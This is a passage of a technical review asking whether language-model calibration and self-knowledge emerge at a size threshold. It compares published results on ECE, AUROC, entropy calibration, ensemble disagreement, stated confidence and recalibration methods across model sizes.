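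Practice on facts a model has not learned can teach it to make up details. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write biographies of invented people without first teaching it the facts. When it then wrote about real people, only 15% of its claims were right, compared with 33% for a model trained on real biographies. If a researcher gives models of every size the same practice questions, the small models may have retained fewer of the facts and so learn to guess more often. The practice would then make their calibration look worse, and the researcher could mistake this for an effect of crossing a size threshold.

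## Comparing base models of different sizes

Base models are the simplest models to test for a size threshold, because no later training has altered their probabilities. Some families also include many sizes trained on the same text, so comparing models within one of these families comes close to varying only the number of parameters.

### What to hold equal

Models of every size should be trained on the same text in the same order. The Pythia family meets this condition at eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, but few model families make their training details public. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared four families in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* and noted that only Pythia's training details are public.

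Training length is harder to equalize, because models can reasonably be matched on total tokens or on tokens per parameter. Kadavath and colleagues trained all four of their models on 850 billion tokens, which is about 16 tokens per parameter for the 52B model but more than 1,000 for the 800M model. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained a 240M model on 12 billion tokens and a 1B model on 52 billion, or about 50 tokens per parameter for each.

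Models of different sizes can be trained on the same number of tokens or on the same number of tokens per parameter. The first option exposes every model to the same facts but gives larger models less training for their size. The second trains larger models on more text, so the extra text, rather than the model's size, could explain any improvement in calibration. A size threshold is more convincing if it appears under both options.

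The prompt must also stay the same across sizes. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with five worked examples than with none, and with lettered options than with a format that required the model to write out the chosen answer. A small model may need the examples just to learn the format, so a researcher should compare the sizes at several numbers of examples, such as 0, 5 and 20. If a gap between sizes closes as the number of examples increases, the small model was probably unfamiliar with the format rather than poorly calibrated.

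Comparisons between model families need more care because families differ in their training text and in how they split text into tokens. When models split text differently, their losses per token may not be comparable. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. Differences in training text are harder to correct for, so a researcher should look for a threshold within one family and then check whether it recurs in others.

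### Telling a jump from a smooth trend

Many measures of error in language models follow a power law:

error = c × N^(−k)

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and k sets how fast error falls as N grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula gives a straight line. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the error by 21% if k is 0.1 and by 50% if k is 0.3.

To test for a jump, a researcher can fit the line to the smaller models and predict the error of the next one. Suppose models of 0.5B, 1B and 2B have errors of 0.200, 0.160 and 0.128. The line predicts 0.102 at 4B. A measured error of 0.10 would continue the trend, while 0.03 would be a jump, provided the margin of error excludes 0.10. The test needs at least three smaller sizes, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

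### Anthropic's 2022 results by size

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from four other benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They calculated ECE from the probability the model gave its preferred option, using ten bins with equal numbers of answers. In almost all cases, ECE fell as models grew. Accuracy rose too, but they found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a BIG-bench task and its calibration on that task.

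They then turned the BIG-bench questions into True/False questions by pairing each with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong answer. Calibration again improved as models became more capable. The 52B model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

On MMLU, replacing option D with "none of the above" made calibration for that option much worse, and 20 worked examples did not help. This limits what we can conclude from these trends. A model must reject every other option to choose "none of the above," so a study of whether larger models get better at recognizing what they don't know should include this version of the questions at every size.

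For P(True), the models judged their own answers to trivia, story-completion, arithmetic, mathematical and programming questions. Their judgments improved with size in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall, and this difference grew with size.

The Brier score did not improve with size on programming problems, but only because the small models got almost every problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

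In another experiment, models of each size judged answers written by models of every size. Answers from small models were always easier to judge, and larger models were better judges. A large model judging its own answers therefore has a harder task than a small model judging its own. Giving every model the same set of answers to judge removes this difference.

P(IK) also improved with size. After training on trivia questions, the largest models had a lower calibration error on new trivia questions than the smallest. AUROC generally rose with size on arithmetic, story completion and programming, which the training had not covered. At 52B, it was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for programming. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on harder mathematical word problems only at 52B, so they did not measure the effect of size on those problems.

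Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite trend with one measure. They sampled 200 answers to each question and used the entropy of those answers to predict whether the model could solve it. On programming problems, AUROC fell as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. This variety raised the entropy, so the models looked uncertain about problems they could solve. A researcher who relied on this measure alone would have concluded that self-knowledge declines with size.

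### How two smooth curves can look like emergence at 52B

The 2022 table entry lists calibration as emerging at 52B because P(True) overtook the standard method at that size. One method can overtake another without a sudden improvement in either. In the invented example below, both methods' errors follow a power law, with k = 0.10 for the standard method and k = 0.25 for P(True).

| Model size | Error, standard method | Error, P(True) |
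|---|---|---|
| 800M | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| 3B | 0.088 | 0.115 |
| 12B | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| 52B | 0.066 | 0.056 |

P(True) improves steadily with each increase in model size and becomes the better method at about 18B. A researcher who tested only these four sizes and recorded only which method was better would report that P(True) "emerges" at 52B.

Kadavath and colleagues report that calibration improves with model size in both the lettered multiple-choice and True/False formats, which fits gradual improvement better than a sudden jump.

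### When ECE falls but accuracy stays near chance

Pythia allows a closer look at the smaller sizes. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested all eight Pythia models on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions after five worked examples.

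On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. So even a 70M model was fairly well calibrated on the task it was trained for. Predicting the Wikipedia entities depends more on factual knowledge, and on that task accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.

On MMLU, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing at every size, yet ECE fell steadily from 70M to 12B. The larger models also gave lower confidences, within a narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of what they can do, even when they can't solve the problems.

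Rising accuracy can't explain this fall in ECE, though it can explain the one in Shen's results for instruction-tuned models. The models' confidences must have moved closer to their accuracy. But this does not show that the larger models gave higher confidence to the questions they got right. Suppose a small model and a large model are both right 26% of the time, but the small one always gives a confidence of 46% and the large one always gives 31%. ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but AUROC is 0.5 for both.

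A weaker preference for certain letters could produce the same pattern. A small model that favors "A" whatever the question will be confident and usually wrong. If a larger model has no such preference, its probabilities will be closer to 25% for each option. That makes it better calibrated, but it may be no better at recognizing which questions it can answer. Reordering the options and computing AUROC would help distinguish the two explanations.

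Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern during the training of one model, Pythia-1.4B. On MMLU, calibration improved while accuracy barely rose, although ECE rose again at the last checkpoint. On ordinary text, ECE soon reached a low level and stayed there while accuracy kept rising. More training can therefore have much the same effect as more parameters.

ECE also fell steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and Flan-T5 (which is instruction-tuned), but the original LLaMA family had exceptions to this trend. None of these results suggests a common size threshold.

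### When the training text matters more than size

Fan and colleagues trained models with 240M and 1B parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material. They tested each model on 20 benchmarks before and after instruction tuning, recording its accuracy and average confidence.

Their measure of "alignment" is the correlation between accuracy and average confidence across benchmarks, which is not calibration in the usual sense. A model that is right 50% of the time on one benchmark and 60% on another, with average confidences of 80% and 90%, has a perfect correlation but is overconfident by 30 percentage points on both. The measure also can't be used to tell whether a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones within a benchmark.

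Subject to that limit, the training text has a striking effect. Fan and colleagues compared models trained on ordinary web pages with models trained on pages chosen for their educational value. They tested the models on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change with educational pages | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percentage points | +5.0 | −4.4 |
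| Correlation of accuracy and confidence | −0.80 | +0.16 |

At 240M, the educational pages raised accuracy but lowered the correlation from 0.68 to −0.12. At 1B, they lowered accuracy and raised the correlation. A researcher comparing the two sizes could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which kind of web page they used. However, the group contains only four benchmarks, so one unusual result could change the correlation greatly.

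The effect of instruction tuning also differed by size. Fan and colleagues asked whether the mixtures that gave high confidence on a benchmark before tuning still did so afterwards. The average correlation between confidence before and after tuning was about 0.67 at 240M but only 0.40 at 1B, so a base model's confidence predicted its tuned version's confidence less well at the larger size. For accuracy, the correlation rose from about 0.50 to 0.60. But with only two sizes, we can't tell whether such changes are gradual or sudden.

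### Why training on tokens can calibrate whole answers

Most of the evidence so far concerns single tokens or answer letters. But a model can word the same answer in many ways, and base models aren't trained to make their confidence in an answer's meaning match how often that meaning is correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why the two might match anyway.

The theory measures confidence by agreement among samples, using the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning.

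The explanation starts with the training loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose the largest group has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could correct this by multiplying the probability of every wording in that group by 0.643 and rescaling:

(0.7 × 0.643) / (0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3) = 0.60

This would lower the part of the loss that depends on the choice of group from 0.696 to 0.673. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

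The theory then assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The question is when this adjustment is easy, since a model writes one token at a time and must start adjusting with the first. For each possible next token, the required multiplier is:

1 − g + 0.643g

Here g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token ends up in the largest group. Suppose the question is about the capital of France and the largest group is "Paris". If answers that start with "It's" end in "Paris" 80% of the time and answers that start with "Rome" never do, the multiplier is 0.71 for "It's" and 1 for "Rome". After rescaling, "It's" becomes less likely and "Rome" more likely.

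To make the adjustment, the model must be able to estimate g. The theory's main condition is therefore that the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It does not have to identify the right answer.

Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof, and the other steps rest on partial results and experiments. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. For example, the researchers would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, because its questions invite common misconceptions.

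### How size could enter the theory

The theory does not include the number of parameters. A small model that has never learned the capitals of some countries can still be calibrated if, for each country, it names five cities equally often and is right a fifth of the time.

The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, with five worked examples in the prompt. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those below 1B. Among these models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

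This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results, where calibration improved with size. The difference may arise because the smallest models fail to connect each letter with its option, which they don't need to do when they answer in their own words. Better multiple-choice calibration may therefore partly reflect a better grasp of the format.

Size could still matter if a model were too small to predict its own answers. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each model and trained it to respond immediately to each question with the final answers the original model would reach. They then measured how far its predictions were from the original model's distribution of answers.

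Each model answered in three styles: a short answer, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. Models were well calibrated when they were good at predicting their own answers. They predicted poorly and had high calibration error when they reasoned step by step, as did the 0.5B model when it answered in full sentences.

The 0.5B model is this study's best hint of a size limit. Its calibration problem did not appear with short answers, so it did not lack calibration in general. The difficulty seems to come from having to predict an answer that could appear in many different sentences. But this evidence comes from one model on one set of questions. To test for a threshold, a researcher could train several models between 100M and 1.5B on the same text and see whether calibration error falls at the size where the models can first predict their own answers.

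### What instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning change

The theory applies to models trained to predict text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred answers. The researchers compared the base version of Mistral-7B with a second version trained on example replies and a third trained on both example replies and pairs of better and worse replies. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two.

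Many other instruction-tuned models were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. A model that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by at most 40 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Apart from this limit, the researchers saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

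Zhu and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in LLaMA-7B. Training on example replies harmed its calibration, especially when another model had written the examples, and further training on preferences did little more harm. The first result may still fit the theory, which predicts calibration on questions like those in the latest training data, because a small, uniform set of examples may be too unlike the test questions. The second result is harder to reconcile with the Mistral comparison, although the two studies used different training methods and measures of confidence.

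Step-by-step reasoning violates the theory's main condition, because a model often can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. On mathematical problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is then right, with a confidence of 60%. If this happens on almost every question, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far too low.

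A comparison of sizes must control for how models answer. The researchers found that some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned step by step even when the prompt asked for a short answer, and they excluded long replies to the math problems. If larger models reasoned this way more often, keeping those replies could make calibration appear to get worse with size.

### Entropy calibration in longer texts

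A model that writes several paragraphs can drift in ways that tests with short answers miss. Cao and colleagues measured this with entropy calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if its average uncertainty while writing its own text equals its average loss on human text:

entropy calibration error = |H − L|

H is the per-token entropy of the model's own text, and L is the model's per-token loss on human text. If H is 2.6 and L is 2.0, the error is the difference, 0.6. The model's text is then more random than human text and tends to become incoherent. If H is below L, the text tends to be repetitive.

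Cao and colleagues gave base models the start of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program and had them generate up to 1,024 tokens. The models came from four families and ranged from 410M to 72B parameters. Their entropy per token rose as they generated text, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. This is probably because a model occasionally generates something odd, which becomes part of its context and makes its later predictions less certain.

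The researchers used a simple theory to predict how much size should help. They assumed that a model goes off track when it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If word frequencies follow a power law, where the word at rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, then the chance of producing such a token after m training tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). When α is close to 1, this chance hardly falls as m grows, because more text always brings new rare words. The theory resembles the argument about facts that appear only once in training.

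If model size and training data grow together, the same exponent should apply to size. The table shows the predicted and measured values of k.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| α in the data | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Predicted k | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Pythia and Llama 2, approximate k | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, approximate k | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The negative prediction for Wikipedia is best read as "no improvement" with size. Taken literally, it would mean that error grows slightly as models get larger, but the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is possible only if α is above 1.

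The power laws fit the measurements fairly well, so the data show no sign of a threshold. From 0.5B to 14B parameters, a k of 0.13 would lower the error by about 35%, and a k of 0.35 would lower it by about 69%. With a k of 0.10, lowering the error to a tenth would take a model ten billion times as large. The match with theory is encouraging, but it is based on only three kinds of text.

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers finished training on better and less varied text. If so, part of the difference in k comes from the data. Someone comparing an old small model with a new large one would then mistake the effect of the data for an effect of size.

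### Disagreement among separately trained models

Another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how this disagreement changes with model size. They split a model's avoidable loss into a part due to disagreement between models, which disappears when the models' predictions are pooled, and a part due to errors the models share, which remains.

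Suppose two models predict the toss of a fair coin. If one gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.5, their disagreement is 0.11 on the study's scale. If both give 0.9, their disagreement is 0, although both are badly wrong. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the models' probabilities are accurate.

The researchers compared models that differed only in their random starting point or training data order, as well as pairs of similar models such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They also trained small models that predict one character at a time. Both parts of the loss followed power laws.

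| Models | k for disagreement | k for shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Character models | 0.08 | 0.17 |

For the Qwen models, ten times as many parameters would lower disagreement by about 24% and shared error by about 47%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. If that share were 10% at 1B parameters, it would be about 14% at 10B. The exact shares depend on an uncertain estimate of how much loss no model could avoid.

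Disagreement between models misses more of what small models don't know. A researcher who relies on it could wrongly conclude that larger models are better at recognizing their ignorance, when disagreement is only capturing more of that ignorance. Questions about invented facts would expose the gaps that the models share.

The study also tested the calibration of the models' next-token probabilities. Across 45 models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, recalibration lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%, so there was little miscalibration left to correct. Good calibration alone does not show how much the models had learned. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each token at its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated.

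Using disagreement to compare sizes requires models with separate training histories. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models which shared more of their training before splitting disagreed less, and that this relationship also followed a power law. If the small models came from separate training runs and the large ones were branched late from a single run to save money, the large models would appear to have less epistemic uncertainty than they do.

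## Testing small instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, but these are harder to test for a size threshold than base models because instruction tuning can change calibration more than a large difference in size does. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. In the Gemma-3 family, from 1B to 27B parameters, ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.48 to 0.66 for the tuned ones. The tuned 27B model was far worse calibrated than the base 1B model, although it answered four times as many questions correctly.

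Size also had no consistent effect on calibration in the tuned models. ECE fell with size in Gemma-3 but rose in Qwen2.5, from 0.33 at 1.5B to 0.45 at 7B.

### Eleven models from 0.5B to 14B

Shen tested stated confidence in five Qwen2.5 models, three Llama 3 models and three Gemma 3 models. Each model answered 1,471 questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 from TruthfulQA, for a total of 25,168 answers. Shen used 200 questions from each benchmark to fit corrections to the stated confidences and the rest to measure the results. The TruthfulQA options needed shuffling beforehand because the correct one was always listed first.

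Shen prompted the models to give the letter of an answer and a whole number for confidence, separated by a comma, as in "B, 85", but does not print the prompt. Cacioli ran a similar test on trivia questions, using the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

Shen handled malformed replies in steps:

- A strict program read replies that followed the format exactly.
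- If that failed, a more lenient program looked for a valid letter and an unambiguous number. It never turned a refusal into an answer.
- An answer with no readable confidence counted towards accuracy but not towards ECE or AUROC.
- If neither program could find an answer, Shen treated the question as one the model had passed to a person.

Ten of the models followed the format in more than 96% of replies and gave a usable confidence in more than 99%. Llama3.2-1B followed it in 28% but gave a usable confidence in 72%. Without the lenient program, Shen would have lost most of this model's replies but almost none of the others'.

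The table lists the models by size, with results before any correction.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23.7% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 24.8% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
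| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 41.6% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.22 | 0.54 | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 50.7% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 0.51 | 67.1% | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

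### Why ECE falls as the models grow

Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both benchmarks, so the fall in ECE came from accuracy rising towards that range, as with the hypothetical model that always states 90% confidence.

Greater caution cannot explain Qwen2.5-14B's lower ECE on ARC, because it was more confident on average than Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows this indirectly, since ECE is never smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B's average confidence was at most about 0.83 (accuracy of 0.34 plus ECE of 0.50, added before rounding), while Qwen2.5-14B's was at least about 0.90 (accuracy of 0.92 minus ECE of 0.02).

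A rapid rise in accuracy can make ECE appear to cross a threshold. Between Gemma3-1B and Gemma3-4B, ARC accuracy rises from 26% to 73% and ECE falls from 0.69 to 0.22. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rises from 24% to 41% between the same two models, and ECE falls only to 0.54. A researcher who used only ARC might conclude that calibration emerges between 1B and 4B.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found similarly high stated confidence in five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, one of them a base model. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of 15,000 replies to factual and mathematical questions.

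Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence in two other forms, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea" and a choice between answering and passing. If all three forms measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance, but the three correlations were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

Models' choices to answer or pass sometimes contradicted their stated confidence. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. With a chance p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above 0 only if p is more than two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, but models passed on 27% of the questions for which they gave a confidence of 90 or more.

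### Whether stated confidence helps to find errors

In Shen's results, AUROC was close to 0.5 for every model below 2B and never exceeded 0.66. Gemma3-12B's AUROC on ARC was only 0.509, despite an accuracy of 89.2%. The model gave only 137 wrong answers, so chance could move this AUROC by up to about 0.05, and the result is consistent with no discrimination.

AUROC does not rise at the same size in all three families. In Qwen2.5, it rises gradually from 3B to 14B on both benchmarks. In Llama 3, it stays between 0.47 and 0.54 up to 8B. In Gemma 3, it reaches 0.64 at 12B on TruthfulQA but stays near 0.5 on ARC.

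Even the improvement in discrimination with size in Qwen2.5 may depend on the prompt. Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA and reports AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. Qwen2.5-14B had led Gemma3-1B by 0.14 with the original wording, but its lead was at most 0.04 with the new one. The result supports Shen's conclusion that overconfidence does not depend on the prompt, but it also weakens the evidence that discrimination improves with size.

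Other measures of confidence detect more of the errors. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested three models with 7B to 8B parameters. The average log-probability of the reply's tokens had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro and between 0.72 and 0.83 on TriviaQA. Asking the models beforehand whether they were confident they could answer gave an AUROC of at most 0.64 on MMLU-Pro, even though this measure used the probability of "yes" rather than just the reply. A simple program could not parse most of the MMLU-Pro answers, so another language model marked them, and some of the marks may be wrong.

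Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on the same 842 questions, after recalibrating each. Confidence stated as a label had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.03 against 0.07). But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated labels had a low ECE because they stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

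### Why temperature scaling fails on the weakest models

Shen tried to correct the stated confidences with temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Both begin by converting a confidence c to its logit, which is 0 at a confidence of one half, positive above it and negative below it:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a number a and adds another number b:

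temperature scaling: σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the inverse of the logit. In each case a program finds the numbers that work best on the 200 questions set aside for this.

Suppose a model always states 90% and is right 22% of the time. The logit of 0.90 is 2.20. Temperature scaling divides this logit by T, which lowers the confidence to 0.75 if T is 2, to 0.55 if T is 10 and to 0.51 if T is 100. The logit stays positive however large T is, so the confidence stays above 0.50 and ECE stays above 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28.

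Platt scaling has no such limit because b can make the result negative. With a = 0.1 and b = −1.46, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.22, which matches the model's accuracy.

This limit affected eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, all with accuracy below 50%. In each one, the program set T to 100, the highest value Shen allowed. Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA ended with an ECE of 0.283, just above its minimum of 0.276. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.69 to 0.26, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03. On more accurate models, the two methods often did about equally well, and temperature scaling was slightly better in several cases.

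*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in two 3B models. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE was 0.57 before correction, 0.30 after temperature scaling and 0.01 after Platt scaling. On MMLU, where the original ECE was 0.18, both methods brought it below 0.03.

After Platt scaling, the relation between size and ECE in Shen's results largely disappeared. On ARC, ECE was 0.02 for the 0.5B model and 0.03 for the 14B model, and it was highest, at 0.09, for the 1.5B model. AUROC did not change for any model, because every fitted value of a was positive.

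### Which models earned permission to answer alone

Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer without a person checking. For each possible threshold, a program counted how many of the 200 calibration questions the model would answer and how many of those answers were wrong. It then calculated a cautious upper limit for the error rate using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for small samples. If this limit was 20% or lower for at least one threshold, the model received a certificate for the lowest such threshold.

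The method is strict because 200 questions are a small sample, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. For example, with ten possible thresholds and an overall confidence level of 95%, a model that answers all 200 questions can get at most about 25 wrong (12.5%) and still earn a certificate for a 20% error limit. For a 10% limit, it can get at most about nine wrong, which helps explain why no model earned a certificate at that level.

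Three combinations passed at 20%:

| Model and benchmark | Questions answered | Error rate on those | Error rate if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On ARC, both models passed mainly because they were accurate. The 14B model answered almost every question, and declining the rest hardly changed its error rate. Stated confidence made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to refer more than half of the questions to a person.

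Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B but did not receive a certificate. Its accuracy implies about 22 errors in 200 questions, close to the limit of about 25, so a few extra errors in the calibration sample could have made it miss the certificate. The certificates therefore do not mark a precise size at which models become safe to use alone.

A certificate also applies only to questions like those used to obtain it. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

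### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Since most of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy, a fairer test compares models of different sizes at the same accuracy. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14B). They took science, mathematics and other technical questions from MMLU-Pro and kept only the 780 that all three models answered correctly and the 656 that all three got wrong, so each model had an accuracy of 54.3%.

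Brier scores on these questions got worse with model size, rising from the 8B model to the 12B model and then by a smaller amount to the 14B model. On the full set of questions, they improved with size, from 0.42 for the 8B model to 0.39 for the 12B model and 0.27 for the 14B model. The models' accuracies on the full set were 37%, 53% and 68%, respectively.

These scores come from probes, not from the models' stated confidence. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Hager and colleagues trained one for each model, using easy questions to imitate a future in which developers can no longer find questions that their models get wrong.

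The way the probes were trained may explain the trend. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so its probe has fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Easy, whose questions are about as easy as the training questions, the 8B, 12B and 14B models were wrong 7.1%, 2.9% and 2.1% of the time. At those rates, they would make about 71, 29 and 21 mistakes on 1,000 training questions. The largest model's probe would have the fewest mistakes to learn from, and that model also had the worst Brier score.

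Another result supports this explanation. Hager and colleagues also trained probes on versions of the models that they had weakened to make them less sure of easy questions. When they applied these probes to the original models, Brier scores were fairly similar across the three sizes.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, because even if size had no effect, their scores would rise in order of size one time in six. The models also come from three developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from differences in training. Keeping only questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong removes every question that a larger model could answer and a smaller one could not. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that this probably leaves the easiest and hardest questions. The comparison is therefore a good reason to control for accuracy, but weak evidence that larger models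 are worse calibrated.

Shen's table allows a rough check using stated confidence. It contains six pairs of models that differ in size but have accuracies within two percentage points of each other on the same benchmark. The larger model has the higher ECE in five pairs and the higher AUROC in three. But the larger model is a Gemma in four of those five pairs, so the higher ECE may reflect that family's high confidence rather than size.

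*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) controlled for accuracy in several ways across a wider range of models and benchmarks. Many apparent advantages in calibration, including some between small and large models, became much smaller, and the model that had looked better often no longer did. A size threshold in ECE or the Brier score is therefore evidence of better calibration only if it remains after controlling for accuracy.

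### Signs of uncertainty inside the smallest models

A small model that always sounds confident may still process a question differently when it lacks the answer. Exploratory work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size tested for this difference by comparing ordinary questions, such as what the freezing point of water is at standard pressure, with questions about invented places, such as what it is on "Planet Xylon". The models answered both kinds confidently.

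A language model processes text in a series of layers. The experiment used the logit lens, a method that shows which words a model would favor if it stopped at a given layer. The experimenter added up the probabilities of words such as "unknown", "unsure" and "fictional". For the invented places, this total rose sharply at layer 11 in Llama and was highest at layer 8 in Qwen, then fell before the output.

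The experimenter then tested whether particular attention heads, which are parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, caused the rise. Replacing the activity of selected heads during an invented question with their activity during a real one lowered the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. The reverse swap raised the total for real questions. One of the Llama heads also directed more attention to the invented words.

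These results suggest that the models detect something unusual but that the signal is lost before they answer. They do not show that the models detect gaps in their own knowledge. A head that reacts to "Xylon" may only be detecting a rare word, and it might not react to an obscure fact in familiar words, such as the location of a rodeo museum. The experiment used a small set of similar prompts and did not test whether the signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Its list of uncertain words also included common ones such as "made" and "up". It included no larger models for comparison, so it cannot show whether there is a size threshold.

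A simple control, a classifier given only the words of the question, would help rule out the effect of unusual words. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on a model's activity before it answered to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, the probes usually worked after only 5% of the layers. But in nine of eleven cases, a words-only classifier did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first worked. The signal did not clearly appear at earlier layers in larger models.

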